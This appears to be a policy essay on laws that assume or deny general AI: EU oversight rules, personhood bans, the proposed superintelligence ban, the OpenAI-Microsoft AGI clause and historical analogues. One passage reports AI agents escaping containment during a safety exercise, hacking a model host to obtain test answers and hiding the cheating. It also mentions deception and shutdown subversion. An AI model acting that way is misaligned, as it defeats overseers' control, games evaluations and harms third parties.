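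If general AI never arrives, Article 14 is useful, but the limits of human attention seriously restrict what it can achieve. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set a clear standard for "effective" oversight, or for how well an overseer must understand a system. Research on other laws with similar duties suggests that inspectors will struggle to test compliance.

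The article's rule for identifying people from biometric data, such as faces, illustrates the difficulty. Except for some uses in policing and migration, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them catches 60% of the machine's false matches. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 16% of the false matches (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss the same ones because they trust the machine in the same way, they both miss 40%, the same as one person checking alone.

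Suppose general AI already exists and a company wants to sell it for screening job applicants. On a strict reading, Article 14 prohibits selling it for that use if nobody can effectively oversee it, because the company has not met the oversight requirement. This would protect the public from the consequences of the drafters' false assumption.

On a lenient reading, a system counts as supervised once the provider has supplied a dashboard, a training course and a stop button and the employer has named an employee as overseer, even if that employee cannot tell a good decision from a bad one. The article's opening words favour the strict reading because they require a result, a system that people *can* effectively oversee. But providers have an obvious reason to prefer the lenient reading, and they assess their own compliance for most stand-alone high-risk uses. Without an agreed test of effectiveness,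 an inspector would struggle to prove a provider wrong.

Article 14 would probably not cover a developer that used general AI only for its own research, since AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and whether the heaviest ones apply depends partly on a compute threshold.

The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to the listed stand-alone uses from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and to AI in regulated products from August 2028. The delay matters little if general AI is decades away, but Shane Legg gives better than even odds of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. If it arrives by then, the oversight duties would begin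 at about the time oversight became hardest.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Some American states have tried to settle by law whether AI can be a legal person, meaning someone or something, such as a human being or a company, that can hold rights and owe legal duties. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) rules out personhood for AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) also lists the weather, plants and astronomical objects. Missouri legislators copied Utah's list into a House bill, *HB 721*.

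AI was a secondary target, at least in Idaho. The bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, mainly wanted to stop campaigners from winning legal rights for animals and natural features, as East Idaho News reported in *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. At the hearings, Nichols brought up a tree that owns itself, an orangutan with legal personhood and a robot brothel. Nichols was also worried about AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the remark "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". Nichols later gave individual accountability as another reason for the bill.

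Laws that deny AI legal personhood do not assume that general AI is impossible. If it never arrives, their references to AI will probably go unused. If it exists, these laws keep responsibility with people and companies, which is sensible however capable the AI is. *Utah HB 249*, for example, defines personhood to include obligations as well as rights, so a developer couldn't escape a lawsuit by arguing that its AI was a separate person who should pay.

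The drafting of these bans is weaker than the idea behind them. *Legal Personhood* (2024), the chapter of the Utah Code that contains the state's ban, defines "body of water" and "land" but not "artificial intelligence". In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asked a court to rule that the Utah law was vague and unconstitutional. Someone could also get around such a ban simply by forming an ordinary company and letting an AI make all its decisions. The company would own the property and sign the contracts, without the state granting the AI anything. Idaho's law expressly leaves the status of existing companies unchanged.

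The laws could do harm if an AI system turned out to have interests that deserved protection, such as an interest in not suffering. Courts could not recognise it as a person, however strong the evidence. A later legislature could repeal the laws, so the harm would mainly be a delay in protection. Whether an AI has such interests is a separate question from whether it is general, since a general AI might feel nothing and a system that felt something might be bad at most tasks.

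Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, combines two separate questions, legal personhood and sentience. It would deny AI systems legal personhood, as the other states do, and also declare them "nonsentient", meaning that they have no feelings or experiences. A legislature can decide who may own property, but it can't decide whether a machine has experiences. If the declaration is true, it adds almost nothing, because the state can refuse personhood without it. Legal personhood doesn't depend on feelings, since companies have it. If the declaration is false, it gives officials a reason to ignore evidence of suffering. Supporters could reply that it would spare courts from hearing experts argue about machine consciousness, but a ban on personhood alone would prevent most of those arguments too. Ohio could delete the declaration and keep nearly everything useful in the bill.

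### Definitions in ISO/IEC 22989

Technical standards can introduce assumptions that no legislator has voted on. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, was published in 2022 by the two main global standards bodies. It defines narrow AI as a system focused on defined tasks that address a specific problem, and general AI as a system that handles a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance. It describes current AI systems as narrow and treats it as unknown whether general AI will ever be technically feasible.

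In mid-2022, the standard's definition of general AI and the accompanying description were reasonably consistent. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and the two now support different conclusions. A model that translates contracts, writes software and explains tax forms arguably handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, so it might well meet the definition of general AI, even though the description places it with the narrow systems of its day. The definition requires much less than matching humans across most cognitive tasks. A note in the standard acknowledges that people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can do everything a human can.

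The standard's account of autonomy has a similar gap. Like the US statute, the standard refers to "human-defined objectives" in its definition of an AI system, but it reserves full autonomy for a system that can change its own goals or intended use without outside control. A system autonomous in that sense might not fit the definition of an AI system. This would matter only if such a system existed, but the people who most need a shared vocabulary for it would then find that the standard's terms conflict.

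ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms and sets no requirements, but other documents rely on its definitions. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, uses those terms, and auditors certify companies against it. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a legal defence to companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001 and met some other conditions. A definition in ISO/IEC 22989 could therefore affect the outcome of a lawsuit.

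Contracts can use the standard's terms more directly. Suppose a hospital forbids its software supplier to use "general AI as defined in ISO/IEC 22989". The hospital's lawyers may have meant systems that exist only in fiction, but the supplier could be in breach if it used an ordinary chatbot to draft letters. Or suppose an insurer covers only "narrow AI". After an accident, the supplier could claim cover by citing the standard's description of current systems, while the insurer could refuse by citing its definition of general AI, and each would have a case. The parties could avoid the dispute by naming the tasks that the software may perform.

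A contract that cites the 2022 edition of the standard keeps the 2022 wording even if the standards bodies later change it. A reference without a date normally brings in the latest edition, so the parties' duties may change without any amendment to the contract.

### Idle clauses and harmful clauses

A clause based on a false assumption usually has no effect if nobody was relying on it. If general AI never comes, Pentagon officials will have wasted a little time and Utah law will contain two unnecessary words. Legislators can remove those words when they next amend the law.

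A clause does damage when it replaces a check that somebody would otherwise have made. An employer who believes that Article 14 guarantees a competent overseer may not test whether the overseer can catch mistakes. A Pentagon official who has assessed every "major" system may believe that those include the most dangerous ones. These clauses need a fallback that works when the assumption fails. For Article 14, the provider could plant errors in the system's output and measure how many the overseers catch. If they caught too few, the system would be barred from that use. This rule would protect job applicants whether the program was mediocre or superhuman.

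The table applies the three cases to each clause. Its last column gives the main consequence if the drafters guessed wrong.

| Clause | General AI never arrives | It arrives in decades | It arrives within a few years or is already here | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535, Pentagon committee | Part of the report is wasted | The committee ends long before | Right subject, weak powers | Mostly idle |
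| S. 2604, the original bill | Officials plan to adopt something that never exists | The plan goes stale | The plan is useful | Idle, with some waste |
| Section 1533, 500-user test | Works fairly well | Works for now | May miss the most capable systems | Harmful |
| US definition, "human-defined objectives" | Works | Works for now | Gives a developer an argument for escaping the law | Possibly harmful |
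| Article 14, EU AI Act | Works within the limits of human attention | Works until systems outgrow their overseers | Acts as a ban, or gives false assurance | Harmful on the lenient reading |
| Personhood bans in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah | AI wording probably stays unused | AI wording stays unused for now | Keep responsibility with people and companies | Mostly idle, but harmful if AI has interests that deserve protection |
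| Ohio's "nonsentient" declaration | Adds little if true | Adds little if true | Adds little if true | Harmful if any AI, general or not, is sentient |
| ISO/IEC 22989 definitions | Usable, but "general AI" may cover ordinary chatbots | Need updating | Definition and description conflict | Harmful where a law or contract relies on them |

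## Should a law name general AI or superintelligence?

Existing laws that mention general AI mostly require a report or deny a right. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger law that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Who could go to prison under such a law would depend on how it defined "superintelligence".

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

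*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI system counts if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also counts if it is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

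The bill they introduced on 23 September sets a higher threshold. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system must now beat human performance in most domains or tasks, not just match it.

The bill would also immediately pause the development of "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan, means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

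According to the summary, the penalties are the same for violating the ban or the pause. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which Common Dreams explains as losing the right to do business.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its wording still matters because campaigners are promoting similar bans in other countries, and the people drafting those bans will look for a model.

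### Does the definition cover today's models?

Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor would have a good case against models that people already use. These models write software, translate contracts and explain tax forms at least as well as many people who do so for a living, and AI has helped to settle open mathematical problems. "A broad range" is less than "most", and "domains or tasks" lets the prosecutor count whichever is easier, when software engineering alone must contain hundreds of tasks.

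The defence would point out that the same models are worse at work that calls for judgement, but this is only a partial answer because the summary doesn't require a system to be good at everything. A better defence is that the definition leaves unclear which humans a system should be compared with. A model may write better legal letters than the average adult but worse ones than the average lawyer.

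The wording of 23 September is safer for today's developers because current models probably don't exceed skilled workers in most domains. But "most" requires a list to count from. Suppose a court accepts a list of 100 tasks and a model beats people at 45 of them, nearly all involving text or code. The model is legal. If the list had 20 more text and code tasks and the model beat people at 18 of those, the same model would win at 63 out of 120 and count as a superintelligence.

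American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and they tend to read ambiguous ones in the defendant's favour. This would protect developers from an absurd prosecution, but it could also remove the ban just when the government needed it.

The phrase "can easily be modified" prevents a developer from evading the law by switching off a system's memory before an inspection and switching it on again afterwards. But it also makes a model's legality depend on what other people can do to the model. A change that is easy for a company with 100,000 chips may be impossible for a student. Engineers also keep finding better ways to use old models, for example by giving them new tools or having many copies work together. A lawful model could later count as a superintelligence because someone else had published a new technique. If the developer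 had already released the model for anyone to download, the developer couldn't take it back.

No known model can do what the disempowerment test describes, if the test is read literally. But the summary's reference to "undermining" the US government is looser, since an effective disinformation campaign might do that without endangering humanity. It would also be hard to prove whether a model meets the test, because nobody can safely run the full experiment.

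Another provision may affect more of today's systems than the definition does. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for, which is a much lighter response than a ban.

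The difference matters because models already deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating. A law that banned any system able to deceive would cover systems that exist now.

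### Is it free to ban the impossible?

A supporter of the ban might argue that sceptics have no reason to oppose it, because the law will punish nobody and do no harm if superintelligence is impossible, and may prevent a catastrophe if it is possible. This argument works only if the definition never covers a system that somebody can really build, and if the ban comes with no other duties.

The Act imposes another duty, the pause, which would apply whether or not superintelligence is possible. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. A company that wanted to train an improved version of a 2023 chatbot would therefore have to wait or face the same penalties as for building a superintelligence.

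Casar stresses that the bill would not pause all AI, and work on smaller models could continue. But the pause has no end date. Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting scarce experts takes years, so the pause could be long. A president who disliked the new department could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

Whether the definition covers real systems is partly a matter of degree, and even a small doubt can be expensive. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and its lawyers see a 1% chance that a court will call its next model a superintelligence. If the penalty is losing the right to do business, the expected loss is $2 billion (0.01 × $200 billion), not counting the risk of prison. The company may therefore drop a harmless product even if its engineers are certain that superintelligence is impossible, because a jury would decide the case.

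Congress could draft a ban that imposed almost no burden by dropping the pause, setting the definition far above any existing system, and letting developers ask a regulator in advance whether a planned system would be legal. A sceptic would have little to complain about, but this version would also do less for someone who expects superintelligence soon. A definition based on what a system "exhibits" applies only once the system exists, when it may be too late to prevent anything. Most of the Act's preventive effect comes from the pause and the rules on precursors, which are also its most burdensome parts.

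The argument also leaves out the possibility that people could one day build superintelligence safely. A permanent ban would then prevent whatever good superintelligence could do, at least until Congress repealed the ban. In an earlier bill on data centres, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. That gives legislators a condition for lifting such a ban, though they would have to decide what counts as consensus.

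### Similar words with different consequences

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had defined superintelligence a year earlier in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Their definition also includes systems that someone "can easily" modify, but it requires a system to have every characteristic on a list. The system must match or exceed people across most domains or tasks and be able to work effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments. A brilliant mathematics program that needed new instructions every hour would fall outside the definition.

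Much less depends on the word "superintelligence" in this bill. The main duties apply to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. The Department of Energy would test those systems for dangerous behaviour, and noncompliance would bring fines of at least $1,000,000 a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The word matters mainly for one of the tasks that Congress.wiki lists, in which the department helps Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. If they can't, some of that work will have been unnecessary, but the tests would still have looked for threats to critical infrastructure, which narrow systems can pose.

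Legislators have also used nearly the same words for something they wanted the government to have. Senator Rounds's Pentagon bill, which the tracking site Bill Sponsor reproduces, would have had the Pentagon plan how to finance AGI. Any system that met the bill's definition of AGI would also have been a superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's summary, and their proposal would have sent its makers to prison.

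| Text | Term | Compared with people | Range | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Act, early summary | Superintelligence | Match or exceed | A broad range of domains or tasks | Ban, prison, closure of the company |
| Ban Act, as introduced | Superintelligence | Exceed | Most domains or tasks | Ban, with prison in some cases |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Superintelligence | Match or exceed | Most domains or tasks, plus long independent work | Study and advice to Congress |
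| S. 2604, Pentagon bill | General AI | Potential to match or exceed | Most cognitive tasks | A strategy for adopting it |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence names superintelligence in its title, but its promises don't depend on the term. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the promises concern frontier models and cover internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

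The accord is only "morally binding", so a company that breaks it pays no fine and nobody has to decide whether its model is a superintelligence. A sceptic could easily accept these promises, since audits are useful for ordinary software too, but someone who expects superintelligence in two years would find them much too weak.

The accord's title could still mislead people. Trump preferred "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and Stanciuc reports that the name won 65% of more than 50,000 votes in a poll of his social media followers. Someone who hears that six companies have signed an accord on super intelligence might reasonably think it deals with machines smarter than people.

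### Could a research definition serve as a legal test?

Researchers have tried to define "human-level" more exactly than these bills do. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues grade breadth separately, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow. They rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as "Emerging" general AI, roughly the level of an unskilled person.

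These levels could fix one ambiguity in the Ban Act. "Exceeds human performance" might mean better than the median skilled adult or better than everyone alive, and AI could reach those standards years apart. A legislator could name a level instead. But a court would still need a list of tasks and data on how well skilled adults do each one, and Morris and colleagues leave building such a benchmark to later work.

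The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues includes tests for ten abilities, which they take from a well-established theory of human intelligence. Each system gets a single score, 27% for GPT-4 and a little under 60% for GPT-5. An inspector could calculate this score, but a developer could easily avoid a ban on systems that score 100% by leaving out hearing, which is worth 10%, and selling the rest. If the limit were lowered to 80%, the result would depend heavily on the equal weighting of the abilities, which a defendant could attack as a choice made by Hendrycks and colleagues.

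The score is also a poor measure of danger. A system with no hearing and no long-term memory could score at most 80% and might still be excellent at breaking into computers. A score of 100% represents the abilities of a well-educated adult, which governments don't treat as dangerous in a person. The danger from a machine with the same abilities would come largely from running a million copies of it, which the score doesn't measure. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define more specific threats, such as "Pandemic AI", a system that could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

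Both frameworks would be useful in a reporting requirement. If developers had to publish scores for each ability every year, legislators could follow progress without agreeing on when it amounted to general AI. But neither framework is precise enough to separate legal from criminal conduct.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft have already tried to make important rights depend on AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence gave it rights only to pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The limit was meant to prevent one company from having commercial control of a technology that OpenAI thought should benefit everyone.

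The clause let OpenAI's board end a partner's rights by making a judgement that nobody could check. As Microsoft's investment grew past $10 billion, that became a serious problem. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion.

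Accountants could measure profits, but profits have little to do with intelligence. A popular but mediocre product might pass the test, while a brilliant system that OpenAI used only for its own research might fail. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, showed how little the partners agreed when he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

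Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their deal in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI still had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so a lot of money depended on how the panel applied a term whose meaning experts dispute. In April 2026 the companies removed that link, and OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress.

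Nobody ever invoked the clause, so we can't know how a panel would have ruled. But the companies had good lawyers, direct access to the systems and strong reasons to find a definition that worked, and they ended up using dates instead. A legislature would know less about the systems and find its text harder to amend.

A statute can improve on this contract by giving the decision to a regulator with no money at stake. Under the contract, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from denying it. If a drafter has to use AGI as a trigger, the October 2025 terms for research methods are a reasonable pattern. Under those terms, an independent panel decides whether AGI has been reached, and the consequence follows on a fixed date if the panel hasn't decided by then.

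### Naming the limit or describing the danger

There are good reasons to name superintelligence in a law anyway. Voters can understand and debate "nobody may build a superintelligence" more easily than a list of test results. Companies and their investors would also learn, before spending the money, that the government would not let them finish such a project.

A shared name can also help governments start negotiating before they agree on how to measure anything. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct American officials to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. The legal news service Out-Law reports that the campaign group ControlAI supports a ban in the UK and has said it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

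Sanders compares the task to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison only partly supports naming superintelligence in a law. A shared fear of nuclear war helped bring the two leaders together, but the treaty they signed in 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which inspectors could count. A treaty against superintelligence would also need to restrict something that inspectors can count.

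A law can instead describe the dangers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* outlines a draft federal law that defines terms including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "frontier model". These terms need careful drafting too, but a court can decide whether a model gave someone detailed help with a nerve agent without deciding whether the model is intelligent. The rule would also apply in the same way if general AI never arrived.

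Specific abilities are hard to test for, and a law that lists them covers only the dangers its drafters imagined. A superintelligence would be dangerous partly because it could find others. A general term such as "superintelligence" would cover those too, which is probably the best reason to keep one somewhere in the law.

A law can use the word "superintelligence" in a statement of purpose, an order to study the subject or instructions to treaty negotiators, because a wrong guess about whether it is possible would waste little effort. Prison sentences, however, need to rest on facts that a court can establish. Under this approach, the Ban Act would keep its treaty aim and its rules on weapons, but its criminal provisions would no longer include the comparison with human performance.

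Sanders and Casar could fairly object that this gives up the ban. A system with no knowledge of weapons might still escape human control, and someone who expects superintelligence next year would want a law that covers it. Congress could address that danger by forbidding particular conduct, such as knowingly running a system that evades shutdown. The sponsors' summary already lists "subverting shutdown commands," which engineers can test for in a program of any intelligence, among the dangerous capabilities that their new agency would require developers to remove.

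## What became of earlier laws for technologies that might never arrive?

Legislators have written rules for uncertain technologies before, and several of those rules are now old enough to judge. In 1968 diplomats assumed that every vehicle would have a driver. In 1984 a British committee proposed a limit on how long scientists could grow human embryos, when no laboratory could come close to reaching that limit. In 1992 the US Congress guessed which machine people would use to copy music. Governments are now replacing much of the world's encryption because of a computer that engineers may never build.

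### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a British government committee on fertility treatment and embryo research. Its 1984 report recommended that researchers should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990. The limit has some biological basis. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard this stage as the start of an individual. Warnock also wanted a number that inspectors could check. She pointed out that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge, *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

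At first the 14-day limit prohibited something nobody could do. An embryo normally attaches to the womb about seven days after fertilisation, and researchers could hardly grow one past that stage in a dish. The law firm Bristows describes the idea of going beyond 14 days as "purely imaginary" for the people who drafted the law. The limit therefore barely restricted scientists, who could improve their methods to grow embryos for another week before reaching it. It may even have helped them. Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, credits the rule with allowing valuable research for more than three decades, and a clear limit probably reassured a public that was uneasy about the subject.

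In 2016 a team in the United States and another in Britain grew human embryos for nearly two weeks and stopped because of the 14-day limit. "We're here sooner than we thought," the bioethicist Insoo Hyun said in *Why this lab-grown human embryo has reignited an old ethical debate*, a news report available from the Center for Genetics and Society. That December the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, held a workshop on whether to review the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research recommended public discussion to inform any change. Five years later the legal limit was still 14 days, and a British bioethicist was arguing for 28.

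The slow review has probably done limited harm so far, though researchers who hope to explain early miscarriages might disagree. Few scientists are ready to keep embryos alive past the limit. In a 2025 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found only a few studies that had kept them alive for 12 or 13 days, all without tissue from a mother.

Warnock's committee didn't have to predict how scientists would grow embryos for longer, because a limit counted in days applies whatever the technique. The word "embryo" has worked less well, because scientists can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, and the 1990 Act does not clearly cover them.

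### The driver in the Vienna convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic keeps national traffic rules similar enough for people to drive abroad. Article 8 (reproduced in Qanoon's *Convention on Road Traffic*, 2020) requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The same article covers people who drive animals. Its drafters wanted someone to be in charge of whatever was on the road, and did not write the rule to prohibit self-driving cars.

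Once companies began to develop automated cars, lawyers disagreed about whether a self-driving car would break the treaty. A first amendment, in force from 2016, allowed driving systems that met international vehicle standards or that the driver could override or switch off. But it was still written for vehicles with a driver. Eight countries, including France, Russia and Sweden, proposed a further change to provide more legal certainty (United Nations, 2020).

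The new Article 34 bis of the 1968 Convention treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national law. Its text appears in a British government paper, FCDO's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021). It took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

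It is debatable whether the treaty needed this amendment. The UK government (2021) considered the convention flexible enough already and called the change "merely clarificatory". An older treaty, the 1949 Geneva convention, also requires every vehicle to have a driver, and its members had not pressed for an amendment. The United States belongs to the 1949 treaty, yet companies run driverless taxis in American cities. The old wording did not stop anyone from developing the technology, so its main drawback was probably the uncertainty it created for carmakers and governments.

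The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic could have avoided much of this by stating what a driver was for. It might have required that somebody be responsible for every vehicle and that something be able to stop it from causing harm. The human oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act has a similar weakness, though an incompetent overseer is harder to notice than a missing driver.

### The Audio Home Recording Act

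For years American record companies argued that taping music at home was illegal, and the makers of tape recorders disagreed. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was a compromise. It protected consumers from lawsuits for copying music for their own use, but it added a royalty for the music industry to the price of digital recorders and required those recorders to block copies of copies.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a study of laws that fail because they rely on a poor substitute for what their drafters care about, explains how the compromise failed. Congress expected the digital audio tape recorder to become an ordinary household appliance. It wrote elaborate rules for "digital audio recording devices" and defined these by their ability to copy "digital musical recordings". But its definition of "digital musical recordings" excluded any recording on an object that also held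 computer programs, such as a hard drive.

The digital tape recorder never became popular at home. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable MP3 player, and the record industry sued it for ignoring the Act. The appeals court ruled against the industry the following June, when the Act was less than seven years old, in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999). The Rio copied music only from a computer's hard drive, so it was not a digital audio recording device. The court recognised that this reading could "effectively eviscerate the Act", because any manufacturer could escape the royalty by passing music through a computer first.

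Consumers also fared badly under the Act. Salon's *Rio's Pyrrhic victory* (2000) recounts that the music industry had accepted immunity for home copying in exchange for royalties. Napster, a service that let people swap music files, claimed that this immunity protected its users. The same appeals court disagreed in 2001, partly because the Act did not cover copying to a computer's hard drive.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* blames Congress for too little humility about the future. That is fair, but may not be the whole explanation. O'Scannlain thought Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose, and legislators had an obvious reason to, since few businesses would have accepted a music royalty on every office computer. A better forecast would not have removed that opposition. When drafters exempt an industry, they take the risk that the activity they want to regulate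 will move there.

Congress chose much broader words in 1998, when the Digital Millennium Copyright Act banned the distribution of any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to decrypt copyrighted works. One of the law's architects said it was aimed at "black boxes", physical gadgets with almost no legitimate use. The feared gadgets never arrived. Pirates used free software instead, and the wording was broad enough for courts to apply the ban to it. But the broad wording also led to a long dispute about free speech, because courts had already treated computer code as a form of expression.

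### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical amount of time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which would exploit the physics of very small particles, could solve some of them quickly. Nobody has built one large enough, and some physicists doubt that anyone will. Governments are nevertheless moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that experts believe would be hard for a quantum computer too.

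They have good reason not to wait for the machine, because spies can copy an encrypted message today and store it until they can read it. The NSA (2026), the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects secret government networks, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the timing to three numbers. An organisation should start to migrate now if

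$$x + y > z$$

where *x* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the migration will take, and *z* is the number of years until the machine exists.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and expects the machine in 15. Then *x* + *y* = 18, which is more than 15. The last record encrypted the old way, in year 8, must stay secret until year 18, but a spy who copied it could read it from year 15. Every other record encrypted the old way after year 5 could also be read before its 10 years are up. To protect them all, the hospital should have started three years ago.

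If nobody ever builds the machine, *z* is infinite and no sum of two finite numbers can exceed it. Under Mosca's inequality, there is then never a reason to start migrating, and the migration is wasted as a defence against quantum computers. The inequality is therefore no argument against someone who is sure the machine will never exist. But few people can be sure about *z*, and the hospital only needs to know whether anyone can rule the machine out for the next 18 years, not whether it is possible. Someone who thinks quantum computers will probably fail may still be unwilling to rule them out for that long.

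The inequality also leaves out the cost of migration, which depends heavily on speed. Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed migration costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. An organisation that starts early can often add the new encryption when it replaces old equipment anyway. The NSA notes that owners may be unable to update the security components in some devices after purchase, so an organisation that buys the wrong device now may have to replace it later.

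By late 2026, governments had already set deadlines for moving to encryption that could resist a quantum computer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031 as the deadline for US federal agencies. President Trump signed two orders in June, one directing a national effort to build a useful quantum computer and the other setting deadlines for encryption that could resist it, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*.

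### A second reason to migrate

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their migration immediately. It cited the long-standing worry about quantum computers, as well as discoveries by AI companies that affect some of the encryption now in use. British officials confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

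Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now but moved the date to the first half of 2027.

Neither company has named the algorithms. Soghoian collects guesses from well-informed outsiders, several of whom suspect elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web. One of them infers that the attack may work on ordinary computers. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies deny any "immediate and widespread threat".

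Because of the discoveries, *z* should now count the years until any practical attack on the old encryption, whether from a quantum computer or from better mathematics. It can therefore be finite even if the quantum computer never arrives. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, said that organisations could not excuse delay by arguing that quantum computers "may never turn up". An organisation that began migrating years ago because it expected quantum computers is now in a good position even if that expectation was wrong.

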